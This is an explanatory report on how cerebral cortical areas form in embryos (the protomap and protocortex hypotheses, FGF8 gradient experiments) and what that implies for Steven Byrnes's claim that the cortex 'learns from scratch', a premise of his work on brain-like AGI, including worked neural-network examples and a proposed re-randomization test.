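# What the development of cortical areas implies for brain-like AGI that learns from scratch

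## The cerebral cortex, its areas and the dispute over their origin

The cerebral cortex is the folded sheet of nerve cells that forms the outer surface of the brain in mammals. In humans it is two to four millimetres thick, and perception, language, planning and voluntary movement depend on it. Most of it is neocortex, the six-layered part that only mammals have. Neuroscientists divide the neocortex into areas that differ in the mix and packing of their cells, in their connections and in their function. The primary visual area (V1, also called area 17 or striate cortex), at the back of the head, processes signals from the eyes. The primary somatosensory area (S1) processes touch, and the primary motor area (M1), just in front of S1, controls voluntary movement. Humans may have as many as 200 areas, compared with perhaps 20 in early mammals.

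Since the late 1980s biologists have disagreed about how an embryo develops these areas. One camp explained them by genes active in the cells that produce cortical neurons, the other by the nerve fibres that later grow into the cortex. The disagreement has become relevant to artificial intelligence because some researchers expect future systems to copy the cortex, which they regard as a general learning machine that starts out knowing nothing. Whether the cortex does start that way depends partly on what its areas are and how they arise.

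### Layers, areas and the structures beneath

The six layers differ in their connections. Layer 4 receives much of the sensory input. Neurons in layers 2 and 3 send their axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output, mainly to other parts of the cortex. Layer 5 neurons send theirs to targets below the cortex, such as the spinal cord, and layer 6 neurons send theirs to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. *Do cortical areas emerge from a protocortex?* (O'Leary, 1989) points out that this scheme holds in every area. A narrow column cut through all six layers also contains about the same number of neurons in very different areas. The notable exception is the primary visual area, where in macaque monkeys such a column contains more than twice as many neurons as in the other primary sensory areas. Every basic cell type that anatomists had identified by 1989 is found across the whole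 neocortex.

Areas differ mostly in their proportions of neuron types. According to *Structural and Functional Aspects of the Neurodevelopmental Gene NR2F1* (2021), M1 has more of the layer 5 neurons that send output to the spinal cord, while S1 has more of the layer 4 neurons that receive signals from the thalamus. Areas also vary in size between species, and not in proportion to the size of the whole brain. The primary visual area takes up about 3% of the cortical surface in humans and more than 15% in monkeys.

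The thalamus relays most sensory signals to the cortex (smell is the main exception), with separate clusters of cells for separate senses. The lateral geniculate nucleus passes visual signals to V1, the medial geniculate nucleus passes sound signals to the auditory cortex, and the ventrobasal complex passes touch signals to S1. Because different patches of cortex receive quite different signals, a biologist might suspect that the signals make the patches different.

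Two other structures matter later in this report, in the discussion of values. The hypothalamus, a small region just below the thalamus, regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature and hormone release. The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, controls breathing, heartbeat and many reflexes, including the one that turns the eyes towards a sudden movement.

### Protomap and protocortex

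Cortical neurons come from dividing cells that line the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities inside the embryonic brain. Each new neuron, which no longer divides, migrates outwards along a radial glial cell, a support cell whose long fibre stretches towards the brain's surface. It passes the neurons that arrived earlier, so the deep layers fill first and the upper layers last. Pasko Rakic (1988), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Determinants of Neocortical Parcellation*, dated the first human cortical neurons to around day 40 of gestation and the last to about day 125, with birth near day 265. Whatever creates the areas must act either on the dividing cells at the ventricle or, later, on the neurons they produce.

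Rakic, a neuroanatomist at Yale, proposed that cortical areas originate at the ventricle. He treated its lining as a mosaic of "proliferative units", small clusters of dividing cells, and estimated that a fetal monkey has about 15 to 20 million of them. In his model each unit produces around a hundred neurons, which follow the same glial fibre and settle on top of one another as a column. Neighbouring units produce neighbouring columns, so a pattern across the lining reappears across the cortex. Rakic suggested that regulatory genes may divide the units into a "proto map" of the basic areas, in which each site at the ventricle generates neurons for one particular area. He compared these genes to the homeotic genes of the fruit fly, which determine what kind of body part each segment grows.

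The proposal assumes, as Rakic spelled out, that some dividing cells are already committed to an area and that the neurons within a column share ancestors. He distinguished a neuron's type from its area. Evidence that a cell becomes a pyramidal neuron early on does not show whether it was always going to be a *visual* pyramidal neuron. He favoured an account that was only partly genetic, in which the units produce area-specific columns and the connections that form later can reduce the number of columns an area keeps.

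O'Leary, then at Washington University in St. Louis, suggested instead that the ventricular lining produces much the same neurons everywhere, and that areas arise from what happens to those neurons afterwards. He called the fairly uniform early structure that he thought the lining generates the "protocortex". On this account, every part of the lining can produce most, if not all, of the basic classes of cortical neuron, and many of the features that distinguish areas emerge long after the last neuron has formed, under influences that vary from place to place. His leading candidate was axons arriving from the thalamus. He called such influences "epigenetic", meaning interactions that shape the tissue after its neurons exist. Biologists now mostly reserve the word for chemical changes that affect how cells read their DNA.

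His position was more moderate than its reputation. He expected the protocortex to have some regional differences from the start, probably including molecules that help thalamic axons find the right region. He considered it unresolved how much was specified early, and thought this might vary between species. He also recognized a limit to his best evidence, which came largely from disturbing normal development. If a piece of young cortex can take on the features of another area, its fate was not "irreversibly predetermined", but it may still have had a default fate.

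Later summaries drew the contrast more sharply. *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification* (2025) presents the protocortex as a homogeneous sheet of neurons on which outside factors, above all thalamic axons, later impose area identities. *Bilateral enucleation alters gene expression and intraneocortical connections in the mouse* (2012) emphasizes neural activity from the senses. Neither version quite matches O'Leary's text, and they differ from each other because an axon can deliver a chemical signal without transmitting sensory activity.

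Most biologists now accept part of each hypothesis. Animal studies have produced good evidence for both, and the two sets of mechanisms can operate at different stages of development. Cadwell and colleagues proposed in *Development and Arealization of the Cerebral Cortex* (2019) that genetic programs set up broad "proto-regions", which neural activity then sharpens into areas with distinct borders. How far this holds for people is less certain, because researchers have little access to human fetal tissue.

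Biologists call a cause *intrinsic* if it lies within the cortex and *extrinsic* if it lies outside. The thalamus is outside the cortex, but the genome also influences its development and the paths its axons follow, so an extrinsic influence need not depend on experience. Proof that thalamic axons create every cortical area would therefore not show that the areas are learned.

### Weights, settings and rewards

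The AI side of the question needs a few terms from machine learning. An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a *weight*, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A unit with inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$ computes

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n),$$

where the $w$'s are its weights and $f$ is a simple fixed function, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero. With inputs 0.2 and 0.9 and weights 1.5 and −0.5, the sum is 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15, and the unit outputs zero. If the second weight were +0.5 the same inputs would give 0.75. What a trained network can do depends on the values that its weights have reached.

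A network's *architecture* is the number of units it has, how they form layers and which connect to which. Designers have sometimes borrowed architectures from the brain. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small feature detector at every position in an image, drew on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's description of repeating modules in the visual cortex, according to *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025). Such a network learns local visual patterns easily, but it cannot recognise any objects before training.

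Training changes the weights. In the commonest method a program measures the network's error $E$ on some examples and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w}.$$

The learning rate $\eta$ is a *hyperparameter*, a setting fixed outside the learning, and so is the number of units in a layer. A network has far more weights than hyperparameters. If 1,000 units each connect to 1,000 others, those connections have a million weights, yet one short sentence completely describes the arrangement.

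Designers usually set the weights at random before training begins (*random initialization*), and the untrained network's outputs are then useless. A *pretrained* network instead starts from weights that earlier training has shaped. Some writers apply this idea to biology and speak of "evolutionary pretraining", meaning that natural selection has left the newborn cortex with something like useful starting weights.

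In reinforcement learning, a system learns by acting and having the results scored by a *reward function*. This is a rule, often a few lines of code, that turns what has just happened into a number. A chess program might get +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and training then favours behaviour that leads to higher totals. If the reward is always zero, training has nothing to favour. A reward function is separate from the goals a system learns from it, much as the pleasure of eating differs from a wish to open a restaurant.

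### What brain-like AGI means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a hypothetical AI system with intellectual abilities as broad as a person's. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of posts first published in early 2022, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asks how people could safely use *brain-like AGI*, meaning AGI built on "similar principles of learning and cognition as the human brain". The definition concerns the algorithm, so such a system could run on ordinary chips. Byrnes does not think it would need a literal body, but he adds that engineers could supply a virtual or robotic one if he is wrong.

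Byrnes expects the algorithm to be a form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a model of the world, uses it to predict the results of possible actions, and picks among them by how well the predicted results score. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he argues that the human reward function centres on the hypothalamus and brainstem, where it marks pain as bad and eating when hungry as good. All human desires, including compassion and justice, would then come from that function directly or indirectly. Programmers of a brain-like AGI would have to decide what to put in the equivalent slot in their source code.

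Nobody has built such a system. Byrnes calls the brain's version of the algorithm "yet-to-be-invented" and guesses that a superintelligent brain-like AGI will arrive in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could be sooner or later.

In his view, today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a different class of algorithm. They get most of their ability from imitation. Training adjusts their weights until they predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of human writing. Evolution gave the infant brain no such record of behaviour to copy. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* adds other differences, including that the models' concepts are not grounded in physical action and its consequences, and that the models have no equivalent of episodic memory, the brain's record of particular events. The boundary has blurred somewhat, since developers now follow the imitation stage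 with reinforcement learning and connect the models to software tools, and it is open to dispute how much of a current model's skill still comes from imitation. The contrast is about how the systems learn, not how capable language models are.

### From areas to values

An argument that runs from embryos to the values of a machine has three steps, and each could fail separately.

1. *How do cortical areas form?* The candidates are genes active in the dividing cells, thalamic axons and the activity they carry, or some division of labour among them.

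2. *What does the answer imply about innate knowledge in the cortex?* A genetic map of areas might do no more than vary the hyperparameters from patch to patch: more layer 4 neurons here, longer-range connections there. It might also specify particular connections that amount to knowledge, for instance of what a face looks like.

3. *What would the answer imply about the values of a machine built the same way?* Designers who copy a cortex that begins with uninformative weights have to shape its goals through the reward function, the training environment and the remaining design choices. If the human cortex owes some of its goals to innate wiring, designers would also have to reproduce that wiring or do without it.

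Neither the protomap nor the protocortex hypothesis settles whether the cortex contains innate knowledge. Rakic's protomap assigns neurons to areas but leaves open what the connections among them encode. Even if genes drew every border, the weights inside each area could start out random, as in an untrained neural network whose designer chose a different architecture for each part. A uniform protocortex would be harder to reconcile with innate knowledge specific to vision or touch, at least when its neurons form, but thalamic axons guided by genes could bring in some structure before birth.

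Innate knowledge in the cortex would not by itself imply innate values. A newborn cortex might contain a rough template of a face but no preference about what happens to the person. If Byrnes is right, that preference has to come from elsewhere in the brain, and the template matters to values mainly as a recognisable pattern that the hypothalamus and brainstem could attach a reward to.

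## What "learning from scratch" claims and what it leaves innate

Steven Byrnes says that a part of the brain *learns from scratch* if its outputs at first help the animal no more often than chance would, and become helpful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. He sets out the idea in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, the second post of his series, which he last revised in January 2026. An empty flash drive fits the definition, because nobody can read anything useful from it until somebody has written to it. His biological example is the hippocampus, which stores memories of events. Recalling them is useful, but a newborn has almost none to recall. Byrnes suggests thinking of the whole cortex as a memory system in this sense, though a far more elaborate one.

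Byrnes counts the striatum and cerebellum, along with the cortex, as parts of the brain that learn from scratch. He defines the cortex broadly enough to include the hippocampus and part of the amygdala. The striatum is a group of cell masses beneath the cortex that helps to select actions, and the cerebellum is the tightly folded structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. Cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the human brain by volume and the cerebellum about 10%, and he puts the total for this "Learning Subsystem" at more than 90%. Earlier versions gave 96%, but he has since taken out the thalamus, which he thinks does other work besides serving the cortex, and the pallidum, parts of which he now groups with the brainstem. The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the "Steering Subsystem", which works from birth and supplies drives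 and rewards. He would not be surprised by minor exceptions, such as a small cluster of cells somewhere in the cortex that produces a useful behaviour without learning it.

If more than 90% of the brain starts out useless, the rest has to produce all of a newborn's useful unlearned behaviour. Byrnes thinks the brainstem can do this, since it has its own circuits for processing sight and controlling movement. In mice, one brainstem circuit detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes the animal run. The cortex may also start learning before birth, since a fetus already receives sounds, signals from inside its body and feedback from its own movements. So showing that the cortex does something useful on the first day of life isn't enough to refute Byrnes. An experimenter would also have to show that it hadn't learned the skill in the womb, and researchers still argue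 about which newborn behaviours are real.

### Three things the claim is easily taken for

Byrnes thinks that learning from scratch does not imply nurture over nature, partly because the Steering Subsystem doesn't learn from scratch, and partly because a learning system need not learn from the outside world. He imagines a bird whose brainstem can tell from the start whether a song is good but doesn't encode how to sing one. The bird tries, the brainstem scores each attempt, and a learning system gradually learns to produce a good song. A biologist would rightly call the resulting song innate, although the part of the brain that produces it learned from scratch. Byrnes invented the example but based it loosely on songbird research, in which some dopamine neurons send what look like reward signals for song quality to the brain's vocal system.

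Plasticity is a broader notion than learning from scratch. Neuroscientists use the word for any lasting change in the brain that a specific condition triggers, and Byrnes points out that almost every algorithm has some variable that changes. For example, one connection in the rodent hypothalamus is in effect a counter. It strengthens when the animal wins a fight, and the animal then becomes more aggressive. The superior colliculus, a brainstem structure that directs the gaze, keeps maps of sights, sounds and eye movements aligned, and it can realign them when an animal wears prism glasses. Byrnes guesses that this takes perhaps eight adjustable numbers. A learning-from-scratch system may have millions, and adding more would probably make it work better after training, whereas it makes no sense to scale up a fight counter. Byrnes accepts that a grey area exists in principle but says the cases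 he meets usually fall clearly on one side.

Confusing "learning from scratch" with a "blank slate" matters most in the dispute about cortical areas, because genes can still shape much of a system that learns from scratch. Byrnes says that 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts of the cortex would satisfy his definition. His view that the cortex runs more or less one algorithm throughout is a separate claim.

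### Where the genome can put information

Genetic information can influence a learning system at seven points.

| Place | In a brain | In an artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rule | How a connection changes when the neurons on its two sides are active | The formula that updates the weights |
| Inference rule | How a neuron turns its present inputs into an output | The function each unit computes |
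| Architecture | Which areas, layers and cell types connect to which | The number of layers and the links between them |
| Hyperparameters | Faster learning in some areas than others, or at certain ages | The learning rate, the number of units in a layer |
| Training signals | Pain, sweetness, an inborn judgement of song | The reward or error function |
| Self-generated training data | Activity that the retina produces before the eyes open | Artificial examples that a program produces |
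| Initial weights | Particular connection strengths that genes specify | Weights left over from earlier training |

Byrnes lists the learning rule, inference rule, architecture and hyperparameters as the innate ingredients of the cortex. He says training signals come from elsewhere, mainly the Steering Subsystem, and mentions self-generated data in a footnote. All of this is consistent with his hypothesis that the cortex learns from scratch. Initial weights conflict with it only if they contain useful information.

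Much of what the biologists found fits in the table. The motor area's extra layer 5 neurons fall under hyperparameters. The paths that thalamic axons follow to each area fall under architecture, which for Byrnes includes the routes by which signals enter and leave.

Summaries of learning from scratch tend to leave out innate differences between areas. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a sympathetic essay on Byrnes's theory, compares the newborn cortex to a neural network with "equal potential" to learn driving, language or many other things. Byrnes's definition doesn't require equal potential. One patch of cortex might learn the rhythms of speech far more readily than another and still contain no knowledge of language at the start.

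### An edge detector with three possible origins

The primary visual area contains many neurons that respond best to an edge at a particular angle. Suppose an artificial unit receives nine inputs from a three-by-three patch of an image, where a bright point counts as +1 and a dark point as −1. It computes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero. With the weights

$$W_{\text{edge}} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

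it detects vertical edges. A patch with a dark left column and bright points elsewhere gives 6. A patch with a dark top row gives 0, and so does a uniformly bright one. Now take weights from a random draw:

$$W_{\text{random}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & -0.9 & 0.1 \\ -0.3 & 0.8 & -0.6 \\ 0.7 & -0.2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The vertical edge gives −1.1, which becomes 0. The horizontal edge gives 1.3 and the blank bright patch 0.5. The unit responds more strongly to some patterns than others only by chance, and nothing that receives its output could interpret a strong response.

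*Genes set the weights.* If chemical labels on the incoming axons make exactly the connections in the first matrix form, at those strengths, the unit contains innate content, because its weights encode a fact about the visible world that the animal never had to learn. This alone would not refute Byrnes, because his definition concerns outputs that help the organism, and the animal gains nothing from the detector if the rest of the cortex connects to it at random. The hypothesis fails for that part of the cortex if genes also connect the detector to something that uses it, such as a circuit that turns the head towards the edge.

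*Spontaneous activity trains random weights.* Before a young mammal's eyes open, waves of activity sweep across its retina. To a cortical neuron that receives signals from a small patch of the retina, the front of such a wave resembles an edge that moves. In a toy version of the process, many units with different random weights receive the same patch. When a wave passes, the unit that responds most strongly shifts its weights towards the pattern $x$ it has just received:

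$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\,(x_i - w_i).$$

Suppose a wave arrives with a horizontal front, so that the top row is silent (−1) and the other rows are active (+1). Suppose also that the unit with the random weights above responds most. With $\eta = 0.1$, its top-left weight falls from 0.4 to 0.26, and its middle-right weight rises from −0.6 to −0.44. After enough such waves, its weights approach −1 along the top row and +1 elsewhere. The unit then outputs 9 for a horizontal edge, 3 for a blank bright patch and 1 for a vertical edge. Other units can specialize in other angles. When the eyes open, the animal already has edge detectors that it learned from scratch. The genome supplied the learning rule and the machinery that generates the waves.

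A convolutional network also learns from scratch, since its weights start out random, but its architecture has a strong inductive bias. A 3-by-3 filter uses the same nine weights at every position in an image, whereas a unit connected to every point of a 100-by-100 image would need 10,000. The designer has built in the assumption that useful patterns are local and can appear anywhere.

In the comments under Byrnes's post, Jan, a reader with a neuroscience background, doubted that a brain could learn everything without a head start. He said people invented convolutional networks because fully connected networks with random weights were poor at recognizing images. Byrnes replied that switching from one to the other replaces one learning-from-scratch algorithm with another, and that he favours inductive biases himself. Byrnes is right about the definition. Jan also argued that we should expect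 evolution to have given the cortex "an idea of what an oriented edge is", because edges have existed for as long as eyes have. That is an argument for weights set by genes, and only biological evidence can settle it. Jan's own evidence is mixed. He noted that cortical neurons already prefer particular angles in animals whose eyelids experimenters had sewn shut. But when Byrnes asked whether that held without retinal waves, Jan answered that blocking the waves disrupts the cortex substantially.

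### A test by re-randomization

Byrnes's definition turns on the word "chance", which needs a more exact meaning. One way to supply it is a test that is this report's own and does not appear in his post. Take a newborn system, measure how useful it is, then replace its weights with random ones and measure again. Let $A$ stand for everything innate except the weights, $W$ for the weights at birth, $R$ for a fresh random set, and $U$ for how much the system's outputs help the animal before it learns anything further. The gap is

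$$G = U(A, W) - \mathbb{E}_R\,[\,U(A, R)\,],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_R$ means the average over many random draws. If $G$ is close to zero, the newborn weights do nothing for the animal that random ones would not do. If $G$ is positive, they hold something useful, but the gap alone doesn't show how it got there. For that an experimenter would need a second animal of the same kind, in which something had blocked all neural activity in the system since before its connections formed. A gap that remains in the second animal comes from genes. A gap that disappears comes from learning before birth. The gene-wired edge detector, connected to a circuit that uses it, gives a positive gap both times; the detector that retinal waves trained gives one only in the first animal. For the untrained convolutional network $G$ is zero from the beginning.

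Nobody can randomize the connections of a living cortex, so for brains this comparison is mostly a thought experiment. Silencing or removing a newborn's cortex is a cruder substitute that can show whether the cortex's outputs help at all. The comparison is easy to make with artificial networks, and Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) made a very similar one in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*.

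They simulated evolution on small neural networks. In each generation, every network trained briefly on a task, and those that did best after training became parents. Offspring inherited the weights their parent had *before* training, plus random noise, so nothing learned in one lifetime passed to the next. Selection therefore favoured weights that were good starting points for learning. In one task, a network had to keep a pole balanced on a moving platform for up to 1,000 time steps. After 2,000 generations, the evolved networks, tested without training, kept it up for 5.3 steps on average. Untrained random networks kept it up for 6.9 steps, and the difference was not significant, so $G$ is about zero by the re-randomization test.

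Yet evolution had put something into the weights that affected learning. Midler and Pan Vazquez showed this with a second task, in which networks learned which attributes belong to which plants and animals. A randomly initialized network needed 1,597 passes through the training data to reach the target, while a network evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148. The evolved networks also didn't follow the usual order of learning, in which networks separate broad categories, such as plants from animals, before narrower ones, such as birds from fish.

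This result distinguishes two definitions of learning from scratch that Byrnes's post treats as equivalent. The evolved networks meet his main definition because their outputs begin no better than chance. They don't meet the version he gives machine learning readers, that the cortex starts from random weights "or something equivalent", because they learn ten times faster than networks with random weights. A complete test would therefore measure how useful the outputs are again after a fixed amount of learning. The experiment is weak evidence about brains, because the tasks were tiny and each network inherited all its weights directly, whereas a genome has no room to list every weight in a brain.

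*Double-Scoring* (2026), a machine-learning paper on "strong lottery tickets", raises a difficulty from the opposite direction. Strong lottery tickets are subnetworks of a randomly initialized network that perform a task without training. The paper notes that newborn hoofed animals can walk although their genomes are small, and suggests that genes shape the probabilities from which connections arise. It outlines a way to copy this, using simulated evolution to adjust the random distribution of a network's starting weights. If such a distribution reliably produced working subnetworks, a fresh draw from it would be as useful as the original, and $G$ would be zero for a system that works at birth. So the replacement weights have to come from a neutral distribution that evolution has not tuned. A network that worked at birth in this way would contradict Byrnes, whose definition of learning from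 scratch excludes usefulness before learning, whatever its source. The hoofed animals are weaker evidence against him, since nothing in the example shows that their walking depends on the cortex.

### Whether a brain has a starting point

In a neural network program, the initial weights are set before training begins. Jan objected that the brain has no such clear boundary between initialization and learning. In his first comment he listed possible boundaries: the formation of the neural tube (the embryonic structure that becomes the brain and spinal cord), the first synapses, the end of the pruning that removes surplus synapses, birth, and the moment when the senses begin to transmit. In his view, initialization and refinement happen at the same time, and assigning a given change to one or the other is a matter of taste.

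He made two further objections later in the thread. The first was that information built into a learning rule can pass into the weights almost at once. In the extreme case, the rule's first step might set every weight to its adult value, and the system would count as learning from scratch even though the information in those weights was there from the start. He could not see what was gained by insisting that the weights begin free of bias. The second was that brains do more than adjust weights. Activity also prunes and adds connections, which changes the circuit and so changes later activity, making the architecture itself partly a product of learning.

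Byrnes answered the question about the starting point with a thought experiment. Suppose people someday write code that does the same useful computations as the neocortex, for the same reason. He asked whether that code might look like a learning-from-scratch algorithm. He thinks an explanation of how the cortex learns language will be about principles of computation, not synapses and migrating cells. Jan thought such a program could conceivably end up working much like a brain, perhaps by a slower route without the shortcuts that evolution supplied. He still expected the design to contain "a ton of hardcoded genetic stuff". He would accept a purely computational theory that put all of it in the learning rule and architecture, but he was not convinced that this describes real neurons.

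The missing starting point is the weakest objection, because an experimenter could in principle measure $G$ at any age and plot it through development. The hypothesis would then be that $G$ moves away from zero only as the system receives activity to learn from. A rule that writes in adult values doesn't count as learning under Byrnes's description of a learning algorithm as changing the brain "in a situation-dependent way". Such a rule is delayed genetic wiring, because it produces the same weights whatever the animal senses.

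*How to Shift Bias*, a paper about learning and evolution, treats strong bias as the analogue of instinct and weak bias as the analogue of learning, which puts the two on one scale. It builds on the Baldwin effect, the influence of lifetime learning on evolution, and argues that under certain conditions a population starts with weak bias and gradually moves to strong bias. A cortical area with a strong enough bias might need very little input to arrive at almost the same connections in every animal. It would still count as learning from scratch under Byrnes's definition, but for many purposes it would behave as if the knowledge were inborn.

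Structural change is the most awkward of Jan's points because it makes the meaning of "the same architecture" unclear. If activity has already pruned the wiring, a test that keeps the wiring and randomizes only the connection strengths leaves some of the learning in place. A defender of the hypothesis could also classify any inconvenient innate circuit as architecture, since a missing connection is equivalent to a weight of zero. Byrnes mostly prevents this by limiting architecture to the *large-scale* wiring diagram, so a genetically specified circuit among particular neurons would count against the hypothesis. But he doesn't specify the scale at which wiring starts to count as architecture.

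The biological claim could be falsified, with some effort, if researchers found a cortical output that helps a newborn animal, traced it to the cortex and not the brainstem, and showed that it survives when nothing in the womb could have taught it. Byrnes allows exceptions, so a single small example wouldn't be enough, but several across the major areas would be. The thought experiment about code is much harder to refute, because it concerns only what a program *might* look like, and hardly any observation of a brain could rule that out. It may be enough for someone who wants to build brain-like AGI, since a program doesn't have to repeat the cortex's embryology, but it can't show whether people's own goals depend partly on connections that genes laid down in the cortex.

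Byrnes says he is "quite confident" in the hypothesis, mostly for reasons other than this kind of evidence. He has spent years assuming it and trying to explain facts of neuroscience and psychology within it. He thinks he would probably have got stuck quickly if it were wrong, and he says he keeps finding explanations that fit. This is some evidence for the hypothesis, but he is also the judge of which explanations succeed. His other grounds are the similarity of cortical areas to one another, the behaviour of newborns, and fine wiring in parts of the brain that appears to be random.

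### Evolved modules and evolutionary pretraining

Few neuroscientists have put the question in this form, so it is hard to say how many agree. One veteran of the field told Byrnes that it was too much like the nature-versus-nurture debate, which people had enjoyed in the 1990s and then got sick of. Byrnes says that Randall O'Reilly, a computational neuroscientist, has explicitly endorsed the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. He expects that Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George, who both build theories of the cortex with AI in mind, would endorse most of it. He also thinks that many computer models of the cortex learn from scratch in practice, whatever their makers believe about the real cortex. Asterisk reports that Byrnes's theory has support in neuroscience but calls it "far from validated in its details".

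Byrnes thinks the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby would probably strongly disagree that the cortex learns from scratch. They hold that natural selection equipped the mind with many specialized mechanisms, or modules. How much they disagree with Byrnes depends on what a module is. Byrnes accepts modules such as a brainstem circuit that detects threats, or a reward for social contact, and he calls himself enthusiastic about evolutionary psychology as a subject. His definition of learning from scratch also permits a patch of cortex with its own learning rule and inputs, although this conflicts with his belief that the cortex is largely uniform. The two sides conflict outright only over cortical modules that contain knowledge before any learning, such as rules about cheating or grammar.

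Byrnes takes "evolutionary pretraining" to mean that the cortex can perform useful behaviours from the start, and he rejects it. A weaker version requires no useful behaviour at birth, only initial weights that allow fast learning, like those that Midler and Pan Vazquez evolved. *Neural Thickets* (2026), a study of the weights around those of pretrained networks, credits the idea to a 1987 model by Geoffrey Hinton and a colleague, in which evolution tends towards starting points that allow quick adaptation through learning within a lifetime. Byrnes argues against the strong version, but if he means literally that the weights are random, that would exclude the weak one too.

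Some AI researchers want to build the weak version. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) proposes a machine with one part that learns by observation, another that learns by action, and a controller that decides when to use each. An outer process modelled on evolution would optimize the controller and the initial states of both learning parts. According to Asterisk, LeCun's general plan for AGI overlaps substantially with Byrnes's picture of the brain. LeCun and Byrnes differ over whether evolution should shape the starting weights.

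The evidence offered for an innate head start often concerns the whole animal rather than the cortex specifically. Midler and Pan Vazquez, for example, introduce their experiment by citing the inbuilt reflexes of biological brains and the genetically guided wiring of the fruit fly brain. Byrnes accepts that there are inbuilt reflexes but places them in the brainstem and hypothalamus. He criticizes two well-known 2019 papers, one by Tony Zador and one by Blake Richards and 31 co-authors, for discussing innateness and learning without considering that the cortex and the brainstem might differ completely in this respect. A foal that walks within hours of birth shows that evolution can build a working controller into a nervous system, but this is evidence against a cortex that learns from scratch only if the controller is in the cortex.

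## How cortical areas acquire their identity

Genes could give one patch of cortex a ready-made skill only if something first made that patch different from its neighbours. Experiments on what creates these differences can look contradictory, since the differences survive without axons from the thalamus in some studies and disappear in others. The results seem to conflict partly because researchers use "area identity" to mean at least four different things.

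### Four meanings of area identity

An area's *position and size* are where it lies on the cortical sheet and how much of the sheet it covers. Its *gene expression* is which genes its neurons have switched on, which biologists use to sort the neurons into types and count how many of each type the area contains. Its *connections* are the axons that reach it from the thalamus and elsewhere, and the places it sends its own axons. Its *function* is what its neurons respond to and what the animal can no longer do if they are lost.

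Cortical areas differ in position, neuron types, connections and responses, and in a normal adult these differences coincide. V1, for example, lies at the back of the cortex, has its own mix of neuron types, receives axons from the lateral geniculate nucleus and responds to edges. But an experiment can change one feature of an area without changing the others. A mouse with an unusually large V1 might still have normal V1 neurons. *Cortical plasticity within and across lifetimes* (2013), a review, lists position, size and connections as separate features that factors within the cortex influence.

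Gene expression also changes with age. *Development and Arealization of the Cerebral Cortex* describes two surveys of 16 brain regions in humans and macaques. Differences in expression between regions were large early in development, then narrowed, then grew again in childhood. The pattern of active genes in an embryo may therefore not be an early version of the adult pattern.

### Chemical gradients and the position of areas

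Cortical areas become visible only after birth, which long kept biologists from finding the molecules that form them in the embryo (UChicago Medicine, *A new model of cerebral cortex*, 2001). Some had suspected that the cortex used a mechanism of its own. In other parts of the body, small groups of cells at the edge of a tissue release signalling proteins (reviewed in Grove and Fukuchi-Shimogori, 2003). In an influential model, such a protein, called a *morphogen*, spreads through the tissue, and its concentration falls with distance from the source.

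Suppose that the concentration falls exponentially with distance $x$ from the source:

$$C(x) = C_0\,e^{-x/\lambda}.$$

If cells switch from one fate to another at a threshold concentration $\theta$, the border lies at

$$x^* = \lambda \ln\frac{C_0}{\theta}.$$

Suppose a strip of cortex is 10 units long, with a source of strength 100 at the front and $\lambda = 2$, and the touch area forms wherever the concentration is between 20 and 40. The touch area then runs from 1.8 to 3.2 units from the front. Doubling the source moves it back to 3.2–4.6, and halving the source moves it forward to 0.4–1.8. With the original source at strength 100, adding an equal source at the rear creates two touch areas, one from 1.9 to 3.7 and the other from 6.3 to 8.1.

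Fukuchi-Shimogori and Grove (2001), in *Neocortex patterning by the secreted signaling molecule FGF8*, altered the signal from FGF8, a protein that cells at the front of the embryonic forebrain release. They transferred genes into the cortex of mouse embryos by electroporation, which uses brief electric pulses to get DNA into cells. Strengthening the FGF8 signal at the front moved the borders between areas backwards, and weakening it moved them forwards. Adding FGF8 at the rear duplicated parts of the area map.

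The duplicates were recognizable by their barrels. In a mouse's S1, layer 4 neurons form clusters called barrels, one for each large whisker. Together, the barrels form a map of the whiskers that is visible under a microscope. Some of the treated mice had a second, partial map in a place that normally has no barrels.

The method is less exact than this may suggest. *Sp8 exhibits reciprocal induction with Fgf8 but has an opposing effect on anterior-posterior cortical area patterning* (2007) is a later study that also added FGF8 in this way. The researchers introduced the gene on embryonic day 11.5, about when neuron production starts in mice, and examined the areas a week after birth. Two or three days after the procedure, the new gene had reached the intended end of the cortex in 105 of the 137 embryos checked.

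The extra whisker map is the best evidence that signals within the cortex determine where areas form. Barrels form around the endings of thalamic axons that carry whisker signals, so some of those axons must have grown to the new site. A protein in the cortex was enough to redirect them, without any change to the whiskers or thalamus. That would be surprising if areas simply formed wherever axons landed, but less so under O'Leary's own version of the protocortex hypothesis, which allowed for molecules that help thalamic axons find the right region. The experiment didn't test what the connections inside the extra barrels encoded, or whether the mouse could use them.

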